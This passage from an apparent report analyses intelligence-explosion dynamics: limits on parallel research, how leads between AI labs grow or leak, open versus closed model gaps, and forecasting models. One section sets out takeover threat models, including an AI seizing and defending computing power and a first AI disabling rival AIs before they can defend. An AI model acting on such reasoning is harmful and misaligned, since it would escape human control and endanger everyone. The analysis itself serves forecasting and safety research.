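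Outside computing, feedback may depend on events that software cannot speed up. Chan and colleagues give the example of biology, where a system might have to learn from experiments that are slow, expensive or hard to interpret. If testing a batch of ideas takes six weeks, a laboratory can complete only eight full rounds in a year, however quickly it designs each batch. More laboratories could test more ideas per round, but they would not make each round shorter.

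This limit may affect what AI becomes good at more than whether it can improve itself. A system could improve rapidly at mathematics, coding and AI research while its knowledge of biology advanced only as fast as laboratory work. Whether a fast software loop would produce broadly capable AI or just a very good AI researcher depends on how far those abilities carry over to fields with slow feedback, which is still an open question.

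### Trammell's limit on parallel research

Even with plenty of chips and data, some work has to happen in order. Trammell starts by contrasting research with ordinary production. A company that doubles its workers and machines can make twice as many goods by doing everything twice, but two teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one useful result. Adding researchers speeds up progress only if they can work on different things at the same time and then combine what they learn.

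Trammell gives the example of trying to make a robot factory more productive. The factory's productivity will not double in the next ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers join the project. The engineers have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, and the results determine what they should try next. A good simulator might let them test many changes at once, but they would have to build it first.

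He calls such tools "parallelization technology". The tools available at any moment limit how much research effort can be useful at once, and effort beyond that limit adds nothing. This limit differs from the diminishing returns that λ describes. With λ at 0.5, a millionfold increase in researchers still makes progress 1,000 times as fast. If the tools can accommodate only a thousandfold increase, the same millionfold increase makes progress only about 32 times as fast.

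What happens in the long run depends on how quickly the limit rises. Take the earlier example with λ at 1 and β at 0.72, where each doubling of software quality raises the pace of progress by 21%. Now suppose that the limit on useful researchers already applies:

- If each doubling of software quality also doubles that limit, nothing changes, and progress still becomes ten times as fast after about 23 months.
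- If each doubling raises the limit by 74%, the pace rises by only about 6%, and the tenfold speed-up takes more than six years.
- If each doubling raises the limit by 65%, the extra researchers only just make up for the rising difficulty of research, and growth is exponential.

These correspond to the three cases Trammell distinguishes: an ordinary explosion, a slower one, and a one-time rise in the growth rate. The historical estimates of *r* don't show which case applies. Trammell thinks research has usually been short of researchers rather than of ways to organise them, so past data contain little information about a limit that would matter only after the number of researchers exploded.

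He identifies two sources of the limit in AI research. The first is that some calculations in training runs and experiments need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run side by side but do not shorten this chain of calculations. Trying every possibility at once is not feasible, since a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion versions even if each parameter could take only two values.

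The other source is coordination, because a million AI researchers need a million useful things to do and have to learn from one another's results. AI has large advantages here, since a new copy starts with everything its predecessor knew and can read all the experiment logs, without years of training. Trammell therefore expects automation to greatly increase the number of researchers who can work together, but that number may still have a limit. The similarity of today's copies is a drawback. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, though he expects developers to be able to make AI researchers more varied than people.

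Nobody has measured how high the limit is or how fast it rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit rises. The test could be fairly cheap, and it would help determine whether the standard projections apply to a workforce of millions.

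### Faster thinkers and more thinkers

Trammell's argument limits what a company can gain by adding researchers, but it doesn't cover making each researcher faster or more intelligent. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that some problems, including examples from mathematical reasoning and physical simulation, need a sequence of dependent steps that no amount of parallel computation can efficiently replace. A faster researcher finishes such a sequence sooner, but an additional researcher may have to wait for the first one's results.

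Suppose a project needs ten rounds of research, each with three days of thinking followed by a four-day experiment, for a total of 70 days. If the thinking cannot be divided among researchers, adding a million more who work in the same way does not shorten the project. Researchers who think 100 times as fast finish in about 40 days, nearly all of it spent waiting for experiments. Chips that run both the experiments and the AI's thinking twice as fast cut the original 70 days to 35. Choosing experiments well enough to need only five rounds also cuts it to 35. Combining these better choices with the hundredfold faster thinking cuts it to about 20.

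More thinkers can still help indirectly by reducing the number of rounds. They can examine each result from several angles or, if there are enough chips, run ten experiments per round. *TasteVal* measures something close to this reduction, because each model has a single chip and runs one experiment at a time. Opus 5.5's ratio of 2.3 therefore means that it reached the expert's result in less than half the computing time on the same hardware. This is different from reaching it in the same time with less than half the hardware, because a longer run gives a researcher more chances to learn from earlier results, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round.

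The test also suggests that better choices have had a limited effect so far. The efficiency of frontier models on these tasks, meaning how soon they reach a good result, has recently doubled every three months. But their best scores within the budget, relative to the experts', have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The tasks also give quick feedback and are easy to check. In a field where each experiment takes six weeks, better choices that cut eight rounds to four would save 24 weeks, while cutting three days of thinking per round to a few minutes would save less than four.

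## Whether a fast loop favours one competitor

Yudkowsky proposed recursivity to help explain why one competitor might leave the others behind. But a fast loop alone doesn't produce such a lead. If a laboratory's discoveries reach its rivals within days, the whole field may speed up together, and that laboratory gains little advantage.

The proposal came out of a discussion of Engelbart. Hanson (2008), in *Engelbart as UberTool?*, asked what odds would have been reasonable on Engelbart's team "taking over the world". Three days later he listed factors that affect how far the best of several competing firms finishes ahead of the rest. Four of them bear directly on feedback loops:

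- Cumulative advantage: the more that earlier wins help a firm win again, the wider the gaps become.
- Information leaks: the more firms can learn about one another's work, the more they copy the best.
- Shared standards: firms with similar designs and processes can make better use of whatever leaks.
- Interdependence: when firms need inputs from one another, a winner's gains also benefit its suppliers.

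Only the first kind of factor widens the gaps between competitors. Hanson thought the second kind had grown stronger over time. Our form of life seems to have eliminated all trace of any other, whereas farming and industry produced much less inequality between winners and losers. He thought the main reason for the change was that information leaked more easily, partly because of shared standards, and he saw the change as a good sign for the future.

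Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added that competitors with very different designs will vary more in how well they do, and may find it harder to use one another's ideas. He thought competitors were more likely to share information if they had similar values and didn't see themselves as racing for a single great prize, so he expected AI projects to share less than Engelbart did. He also mentioned factors that other people emphasised, such as outside limits on market share, a lack of ambition, binding agreements to share the proceeds, and winners that split into several competitors. Finally, he distinguished a good design, which many can use at once unless patents prevent it, from computing power, which an AI could seize and then defend against other AIs.

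Recursivity is related to cumulative advantage because it affects how quickly one win contributes to the next. A fast loop therefore leads to a single winner only if a competitor's gains return to it faster than they leak to rivals. Suppose that every discovery leaks after six months. A laboratory whose loop takes six months per turn is then one turn ahead of its rivals, while one whose loop takes a month is six turns ahead. With a gain of 25% per turn, the lead is 1.25-fold in the first case and 3.8-fold in the second.

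### A constant delay and a growing lead

The same delay can correspond to a small lead or an enormous one. If two companies follow the same path 4.5 months apart, and software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the leader's software is always twice as efficient as the follower's.

Now suppose each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, as in the projection by Chan and colleagues. The table shows each company's efficiency as a multiple of its starting level.

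| Months since the leader started | Leader | Follower | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 2-fold |
| 9 | 5.2 | 2 | 2.6-fold |
| 13.5 | 25 | 5.2 | 4.8-fold |
| About 17 | 512 | 17 | 30-fold |
| 18 | 3,400 | 25 | 136-fold |

The follower always reaches each level 4.5 months after the leader. By the leader's ninth doubling, after about 17 months, the lead has grown from twofold to thirtyfold, even though the follower hasn't slowed down or made any mistakes.

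Less than a month after the last row, the equation makes the lead infinite. A minimum length for each turn prevents this. If doublings could never take less than a month, the lead would settle at about 23-fold. Once both companies are doubling at a steady pace,

lead = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

A faster loop therefore increases the lead if rivals still take as long to copy the leader's advances. But rivals may also copy faster. If progress and copying both become ten times as fast, a twofold lead remains twofold.

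*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) used historical analogies to argue that one project could gain enough of an advantage to take over the world even if takeoff were slow. Kokotajlo later found that he had made an important mistake by confusing a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A company whose private ideas are worth one doubling is 4.5 months ahead when a doubling takes 4.5 months. If most progress comes from shared ideas and speeds up tenfold, the same private ideas put the company only two weeks ahead.

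Whether followers catch up faster as AI improves therefore depends largely on what delays them. Those who rely on published methods and AI research tools may, but those who have to wait for a rival's researcher to change jobs, or for a new data centre, probably won't.

### How gains spread and how companies keep them

Hoffman argues in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* that self-improvement leads to a single winner only if it is the fastest way to improve an AI. If developers share their algorithms or license them for a fee, anyone can assemble a leading AI whenever it is profitable. If they keep their algorithms secret and put most of their effort into private improvements, one project could gain a large advantage.

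Hoffman also models an AI that designs its own software but has to buy its hardware, so it must divide its effort between improving its algorithms and earning money. If software and hardware contribute equally, the AI grows fastest by splitting its effort evenly, whatever the price of hardware. If software contributes twice as much, the AI still grows fastest by spending a third of its effort on earning money. An AI trying to improve itself as fast as possible would therefore keep trading with the rest of the economy, unless it could borrow enough to cover its hardware. The model expresses Hanson's interdependence mathematically, although an AI can buy chips from a supplier without revealing any algorithms to rivals.

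Burtsev lists several ways improvements can pass between AI developers. Developers watch their competitors, exchange scientific information, reuse software, hire from the same pool of people and depend on shared infrastructure. Sometimes they can use the same models and tools.

Selling access to a model matters especially for recursive self-improvement, because a rival can use a model that is good at AI research without knowing how its developer built it. The rival gets research labour, and the developer gets money that it can spend on chips. A developer that refuses to sell keeps the labour to itself but gives up the revenue.

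Companies can also compromise by keeping a model to themselves or a few partners before selling it widely. Google DeepMind gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and released it publicly on 13 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The value of such a head start depends on how long each turn of the loop takes. Three months of private use may be too short for a large model to help produce its successor, but it is long enough for many rounds of improvement to scaffolds and training code.

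*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives three reasons why innovations may fail to spread to competitors: they depend on private data, the company that developed them keeps the algorithm secret, or they work only with that company's particular combination of models, hardware and scaffolds. It argues that developers with smaller budgets still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared. Catching up later would help them little if the leader's advantage becomes decisive within a year or two.

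The best evidence on how much companies keep to themselves comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). The paper covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It compares each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with the computation used to train it. It then estimates how much of the variation in scores came from computation, from progress shared across the field, and from lasting differences between companies.

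Over the period, shared progress reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. Differences between companies were also large. DeepSeek used computation about 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. So companies seem to have methods that their rivals lack.

Those secret methods did little to determine who had the best model, though they mattered more for building small, efficient ones. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to computation, which grew about 5,000-fold between the top models at the start and end of the period. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to computing power.

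Even within one company, some models used computation far more efficiently than others. After allowing for the developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Specialised models probably explain some of this variation, but it also suggests that companies can't always repeat their own best results. If so, rivals would find those results harder to copy.

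These findings come from a time when computing power was growing very quickly and AI did little of the research. If software alone drove an explosion, private algorithms could matter much more than they did before 2025. Control of computing power would matter too, since a company with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many AI researchers and far more experiments. Chips also can't leak as algorithms can, so a rival could use a stolen algorithm at once, but only on the chips it had.

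### How far apart competitors are

The leading companies are close together by public measures. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as Mantell and Stewart report, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Google had been much further behind in early September, when its new Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157.

Epoch AI has also compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Between January and late May 2026, the best open model was on average 8 points and four months behind the best closed one. If 8 points correspond to four months, Google's 3-point gap in October was equivalent to about six weeks.

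In the four-month figure, an open model has caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. Requiring a higher score raises the gap to six months. The gap averaged three months between 2023 and October 2025, so it seems to have widened slightly.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports a similar result using a newer measure. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it has grown since then because no better open model has appeared.

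Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the gap between open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete, and finds that open models are about 4.4 months behind. Task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. If the doubling time fell to one month and the delay stayed the same, they could handle tasks 21 times as long. The gap may currently be closing on this measure, because task length for open models doubles every 3.9 months.

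The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open model matches closed models from six to seven months earlier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a similar estimate of four to seven months from a British government institute.

All of these gaps probably understate the leaders' advantage. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimize more aggressively for the public tests. Companies with closed models also don't always release their best ones. If a closed model had been in internal use for 12 weeks before its release, a public gap of 64 days would mean an actual gap of about 148 days.

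The gaps show roughly how long a leader has before others can match its released models. They don't directly measure leakage, because a follower may have copied the leader, found the same idea independently or bought more chips. The largest training runs take three months or more, and the gaps are not much longer than that, so a leading company seems to complete about one full turn of the loop, or perhaps two, before an equally capable model is available to everyone.

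The October scores show little sign that the gaps between the top companies are widening, though one might expect them to widen if AI research already strongly favoured whoever was ahead. But people still do much of the most important work, so current gaps are weak evidence about what would happen if AI did all of it.

### From a lead to control

Even a large lead doesn't necessarily give one competitor control over the others. According to Hanson, competitors may all survive if each can adapt to a different niche, and the effect of a better product depends on how sensitive customers are to quality. A company whose software is 30 times as efficient might take the whole market, or it might have much lower costs while its rivals keep their existing customers.

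The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider a more hostile case, in which the first advanced AI tries to disable all others before they can defend themselves. The second AI begins its takeoff some time after the first, and both takeoffs last equally long. The first AI wins if

attack time < lag + defence time

where the attack and defence times are how long each side needs to prepare once its takeoff ends. For example, suppose that an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3, and the second AI is 15 days behind. Its defence is ready 18 days after the first AI finishes its takeoff, well before the attack. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes only 6, the defence comes far too late.

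The length of the takeoff doesn't appear in the condition, because it delays both AIs equally. If the other times are the same, the same AI wins whether the takeoff lasts ten years or ten days.

The other times may not be the same, though. In the table above, a delay of 4.5 months goes with a twofold lead early on and a thirtyfold lead later. An AI that is 30 times as efficient as its rival could probably prepare an attack more quickly than one that is twice as efficient. A fast takeoff could therefore help the leader by shortening the attack time, even though the model treats takeoff speed and attack time as separate. It could also help the follower if the same advances made defences quicker to build. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attackers have the advantage in cybersecurity when both sides invest little, but that the balance may shift towards defenders as investment grows.

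### A field that improves faster than its members

Sharing can reduce a leader's advantage, but it can also affect whether an advantage grows across the whole field. Burtsev's reproduction number measures whether a small advantage grows or fades over successive turns. He extends it from one developer to several by giving each developer a number for the improvements it passes back to itself and a separate number for those it receives from each rival. Whether an advantage grows across the field depends on all of these numbers together.

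Suppose that two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own. An advantage worth 100 units in the first laboratory shrinks to 70 after one turn, 49 after two and 34 after three. Now let each laboratory also gain 0.4 units from every unit the other has:

| Turn | First laboratory | Second laboratory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| 2 | 65 | 56 | 121 |

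The total grows by 10% per turn, because the field's reproduction number is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. Neither laboratory can sustain self-amplifying progress alone, but the two can do it together. (In mathematical terms, the field's number is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that holds all the separate numbers.)

The exchange has to go both ways. If the second laboratory learns from the first but shares nothing in return, its advantage rises for a few turns and then fades, and the field's number remains 0.7. A secretive laboratory can therefore weaken a loop that its own progress depends on. It may still prefer secrecy, because leading a slower field can be more profitable than being one of several equals in a faster one.

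Burtsev simulates three arrangements to show how openness, effort and delay could interact. Effort is relative to his standard scenario, and the last two columns use the same two markers as his single-developer model.

| Arrangement | Research effort | Delay before gains return | Years to human-level AI | Further years to AI far beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.40 | 6.13 |
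| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.75 | 2.82 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 8.97 | 4.45 |

The closed laboratories have the shortest delay but take the longest to get from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The gaps between them gradually widen as differences in their internal loops add up. In the open ecosystem, every developer has a reproduction number below 1, effort is lower and gains take longer to return, but strong sharing cuts the time from human-level AI to AI far beyond it to less than half that of the closed laboratories. The global competition reaches human-level AI first because its developers put in more effort.

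These results depend on how much sharing Burtsev assumed, and nobody has measured how much one laboratory's discoveries raise another's productivity. But the simulations show that AI does not necessarily improve fastest under the arrangement that gives each laboratory the fastest internal loop.

Fast compounding and dominance by one competitor are therefore separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. If capability doubles every month but discoveries leak within half a month, the leader is only about 1.4 times as capable as its followers. If capability doubles once a year but followers stay five years behind, perhaps because they can't get enough chips, the leader is 32 times as capable. So Hanson could expect very fast growth without a single winner and not contradict himself. Someone who expects a single winner has to show that the leader will keep its gains private for many cycles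 of the loop or control a resource its rivals can't copy.

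## Forecasts that combine these quantities, and how to check them

A forecast of an intelligence explosion needs a value for every quantity in the loop, but researchers have measured few of them. Forecasters so far choose a plausible range for each quantity, run many simulations, and count how many end in an explosion. That number depends on the ranges they choose and on whether the simulation includes the time each turn of the loop takes.

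### A sudden jump, then feedback

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden simulate software progress after AI takes over all the research at one company, whose computing power stays constant. They imagine that the company can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which increases research labour 900-fold. Three parameters drive the results:

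- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves as soon as the company starts using these systems. The range is 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research, *r*, determine whether progress then accelerates. After an adjustment for limited computing power, the range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Progress accelerates above 1.
- The distance to the ceiling is how much more efficient software can become. The range is 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates.

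Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress in a single year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. They attribute half of recent progress to software and half to computing power, so three years' worth of AI progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

The initial speed-up accounts for most of the one-year result. If software improves six times as fast for a year, with no further acceleration, it reaches the required six years of software progress. Davidson and Houlden assume the initial speed-up is equally likely to fall in each doubling between 2 and 32, which gives a 60% chance that it exceeds 6. Ten years of AI progress in one year requires a speed-up of 20, which has a 17% chance. Their simulations, which include feedback, gave 57% and 18%. Over a year, the cases in which feedback accelerates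 progress roughly cancel those in which progress slows.

Feedback matters much more over shorter periods. The simulations gave a 41% chance of three years of progress within four months, about twice the chance from the initial speed-up alone. They also gave a 12% chance of ten years of progress in that time, which no initial speed-up in the range could produce without feedback.

The median speed-up of 8 is lower than most of the estimates behind it. Five AI researchers gave estimates of the overall effect which implied that software would improve about 10 times as fast. When they estimated each source of speed-up separately, the figure was 28. A simple economic formula gives 15, the product of a factor of 5.5 from faster thinking and 2.8 from greater numbers. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure because weaker AI systems will probably have made the easiest discoveries already. But the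 formula sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments, to 1. If σ were 0.5 and the two inputs mattered equally at the start, 900 times the labour would at most double research effort, and a factor of 2 is the bottom of their range.

Their value for *r* also depends on several guesses. It starts at 1.4, an estimate from computer vision, and doubles because better training makes researchers more capable as well as more numerous. Improvements after pre-training raise it to 4. Corrections for a fixed supply of chips then lower it to 1.7, and a correction for ideas getting harder to find before full automation lowers it to 1.2. Without the doubling for capability, the same steps would end at 0.6, and progress would slow after the initial jump.

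Davidson and Houlden say that their initial speed-up already allows for the training time in each turn. In their units, software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up means a doubling every 11 days. If training runs still took three months, each would have to produce eight doublings. Because their units count greater ability as well as efficiency, eight doublings correspond to about a 16-fold gain in training efficiency per run, which is a lot to expect from the first runs after automation.

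In one variant of the model, training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. The chance of three years of progress in one year is then 57% instead of 56%, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year is 19% instead of 17%. These small changes are weak evidence that training time is unimportant, because the variant keeps the number of doublings per run constant and doesn't test whether the first run is too long. Davidson's retraining spreadsheet, which starts with runs of a specified length, gives much larger delays.

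In another variant, which changes the result more, AI speeds up research gradually over five years. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%, because the simulation starts earlier, when software is further from its ceiling and *r* is higher.

### From *AI 2027* to the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, described a much faster takeoff, with a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence arriving within months of one another in 2027. The forecast behind it relied on estimates of how long human researchers would need to develop superhuman AI without AI's help. If they would need 20 years, for example, and AI made the work 100 times as fast, it would take about ten weeks. This calculation assumes that training runs speed up as much as the rest of the work, unless the estimated speed-up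 already allows for the time they take. Forethought estimated a roughly 20% chance of an explosion faster than the scenario's median.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo and others run, compared the scenario with events and found that progress had been about 70% to 90% as fast as predicted. At 75% of the predicted pace, AI would be able to replace a leading company's programmers by mid-2027. However, the estimated speed-up of AI research, the measure closest to the strength of the loop, was much further behind than the others, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. The comparison also covers only the years before full automation, so it cannot test the scenario's takeoff.

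By then the group had replaced the model behind the scenario. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has three stages. First, AI automates coding. Next, it develops research taste, the ability to choose directions and to select and interpret experiments, until it matches the best human researcher. Finally, it improves itself without people. Davidson and Houlden concentrate on efficiency, but the fastest takeoffs in this model usually come from better research taste. If taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of research, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without more chips.

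With settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of its authors, the model gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of automated coding and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy.

The first version took METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete and extended the trend until AI could do all coding. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the model has 33 parameters, and that changing one assumption about the trend could move the forecast date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The paper's simpler model has eight parameters and predicts 99% automation of AI R&D around 2032.

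The August 2026 version adds two other ways to date automated coding, one based on company revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI makes programmers twice as fast today, that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a speed-up of 20. That quantity then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts automated coding in spring 2028. Surveys at Anthropic suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would move the date to late 2027. It is mildly reassuring that all three methods gave similar dates, but the same people chose the parameters for each, and they acknowledge that they may have favoured values that fit their existing views.

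*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also accounts for the time needed to retrain models with new algorithms, which the forecasters had left out until recently. Their model now simulates the leading system's training run, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. They suspect that it still leaves out other delays of this kind. Halstead forecasts the takeoff from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. To allow for these other delays, he gives each simulation a 25% chance that this takeoff takes at least six months.

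All these dates assume that developers move as fast as technically feasible, so a delay caused by a government restriction or a voluntary pause would not show that the model was wrong.

### Ord's doubts

In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he considers one credible. He gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that is able to take over the world and has at least doubled the pace of science. He could not rule out that it would arrive within nine months.

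Ord's doubt is partly about what AI research requires. If researchers mostly make small changes to existing systems and keep what works, AI could do the same and growth might be explosive. But progress may also depend on rare new ideas, such as connectionism, which aims to build intelligence from networks of simple units. He thinks models have not yet shown they can produce such ideas.

Evidence since then makes it harder to say that AI can only tinker. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours and proved that the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down in finite time. The problem was difficult, but mathematicians had already stated it precisely and a computer could check the answer, whereas neither is true of the search for the next approach to AI.

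Ord also gives more weight to the length of a turn than the other forecasters do. The minimum length he expects rules out a singularity, but it still allows an explosion in the looser sense of years of progress happening within months.

Ord's judgement therefore conflicts less with Davidson and Houlden's than it appears to. Their 60% is conditional on AI having already automated all research and on nobody pausing to check the results. Ord's "probably", which he did not quantify, also covers the chance that AI never automates all research.

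### Ceilings that cut an explosion short

Software cannot improve forever, since no program could make a pocket calculator perform like a top expert. Davidson and Houlden estimate how much further it can improve by comparing AI with the brain. They suppose that training the first AI able to automate research takes about 10⁴ times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning, with a range of 10² to 10⁶. They then multiply this by a further factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ for ways to learn more efficiently than people do. For example, people see very little data for the size of their brains and spend much of their time learning things unrelated to AI research. Davidson and Houlden say the estimate is massively uncertain and involves a fair amount of guesswork.

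Ord lists other ceilings, several of which could be much lower. The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible program, and the best silicon chip far short of what physics allows. Training data may contain little about skills that people do not write down. An explosion could also stall because of a weakness in the system that started it, or because the system becomes too complex to improve. Different explosions could end at different levels of intelligence.

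A ceiling can affect growth long before software reaches it. In Davidson and Houlden's model, *r* falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress stops accelerating when *r* falls to 1. By then, software has completed a fraction 1 − 1/*r* of the doublings between its starting level and the ceiling, where *r* is the starting value. The table shows how much software improves before that point.

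| Starting *r* | Ceiling at 10⁶-fold | Ceiling at 10¹¹-fold | Ceiling at 10¹⁶-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10-fold | 70-fold | 460-fold |
| 2.4 | 3,200-fold | 2.6 million-fold | 2 billion-fold |
| 3.6 | 22,000-fold | 88 million-fold | 360 billion-fold |

At the forecast's median values, a starting *r* of 1.2 and a ceiling of 10¹¹, the pace of progress rises by only about 25% to 30% after the initial jump and then begins to fall. Doubling the starting *r* to 2.4 makes the pace rise more than 25-fold, which is much closer to the classic explosion.

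The burst could be even shorter. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, researchers whom Forethought cites as sceptics, doubt that an explosion would improve algorithms more than about tenfold, which is roughly a year of AI progress at recent rates. With the median initial speed-up, that improvement would take about three months, and progress would then slow down.

The steady fall in *r* is an assumption, and Davidson and Houlden say it could be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early if large improvements require experiments that the company lacks the chips to run, or they might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of its limit.

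### The 17-month projection and a three-month training run

The projection by Chan and colleagues, in which progress becomes ten times as fast in 17 months, includes no ceiling and no time for training. Its first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, so the second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. The largest training runs can take three months or more. From the third doubling onwards, a run that long must deliver more than one doubling, or improvements must reach the AI researchers without a new run.

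The next table divides the projection into three-month runs. The middle column shows the gain each run would have to deliver. The last column uses the same equation, but the AI workforce improves only at the end of each run, while new ideas get harder to find as soon as researchers have found the easy ones.

| Run | Gain the projection requires | Gain if AI researchers improve only between runs |
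|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 2 | 1.7-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 3 | 2.0-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 4 | 2.5-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 5 | 4.4-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 6 | 58-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Total after 18 months | 3,400-fold | 28-fold |

The first year of the projection looks feasible. By the sixth run, a single generation of AI researchers would have to make software 58 times as efficient, and the equation assumes that they become more productive as they do it. If the workforce has to wait for each run to finish, software takes about 25 months instead of 17 to reach the projection's ninth doubling. Growth still accelerates, because each run delivers more than the one before.

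Developers could do better than the last column by shortening their training runs, or by improving the workforce between runs with post-training and better scaffolds. They could also do worse, because the calculation allows no time for testing a model or preparing its training. The projection is therefore hard to dismiss for the first year, but its last few months depend on turns much shorter than today's.

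### What would show that a loop is compounding

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human expert when a model can complete it about half the time. Chan and colleagues report that the horizon doubled roughly every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster rate continued for another 18 months, a horizon of 16 hours would grow to about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work.

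The faster doubling is not sufficient evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Companies were buying far more chips and hiring more researchers at the time, and they had discovered how to train models to reason. Any of these could have raised the growth rate without help from AI.

The loop can also be strong without fast progress. Suppose that research inputs must triple every year to keep algorithms improving at a steady pace. If growth in staff and chips slows to 1.5-fold a year, but AI doubles what they can accomplish each year, inputs still triple. The pace of progress would stay the same, although AI now supplied more than half of the growth in inputs. Progress could even slow while the loop grew stronger, if outside investment fell quickly enough.

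Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposes a more direct test. A system shows "recursive gain" if it helps to build a successor that is better at making the next improvement, either because the successor needs less work for an improvement of similar size or because it achieves a bigger one with the same work. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue over several generations. The improvement has to be measured from each system's own level, because a new model may easily reach an old target without being any better at improving on itself.

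Anthropic's code-optimisation test measures how well each model improves a small separate system, so it does not meet this standard. To apply Sunehag's criterion, a company could ask two successive models to make the newer one 10% more efficient, giving both the same chips and human help, and compare how much work each needs.

Progress can also accelerate even if each improvement takes more work than the last. Sunehag notes that GitHub, where programmers store and share code, recorded 7.38 billion changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Some of that code will help train later models. If the amount of work grows fivefold and each improvement takes twice as much work, improvements arrive 2.5 times as often.

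The result of Sunehag's test depends on whether it counts human work or machine work. Suppose improving one generation of a model took 1,000 hours of human work and a million units of computation, and improving the next takes 100 hours and ten million units. If human work was the bottleneck, progress speeds up, but the computation needed for each improvement is growing and may become the next bottleneck.

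### One record on several scales

Even a perfect record of capability can look different depending on the units. Ord gives chess as an example. Elo ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten. The table, which ignores draws, shows a program that gains 100 points a year.

| Year | Elo gain | Odds against a fixed opponent | Chance of winning |
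|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 3 to 1 | 76% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 6 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

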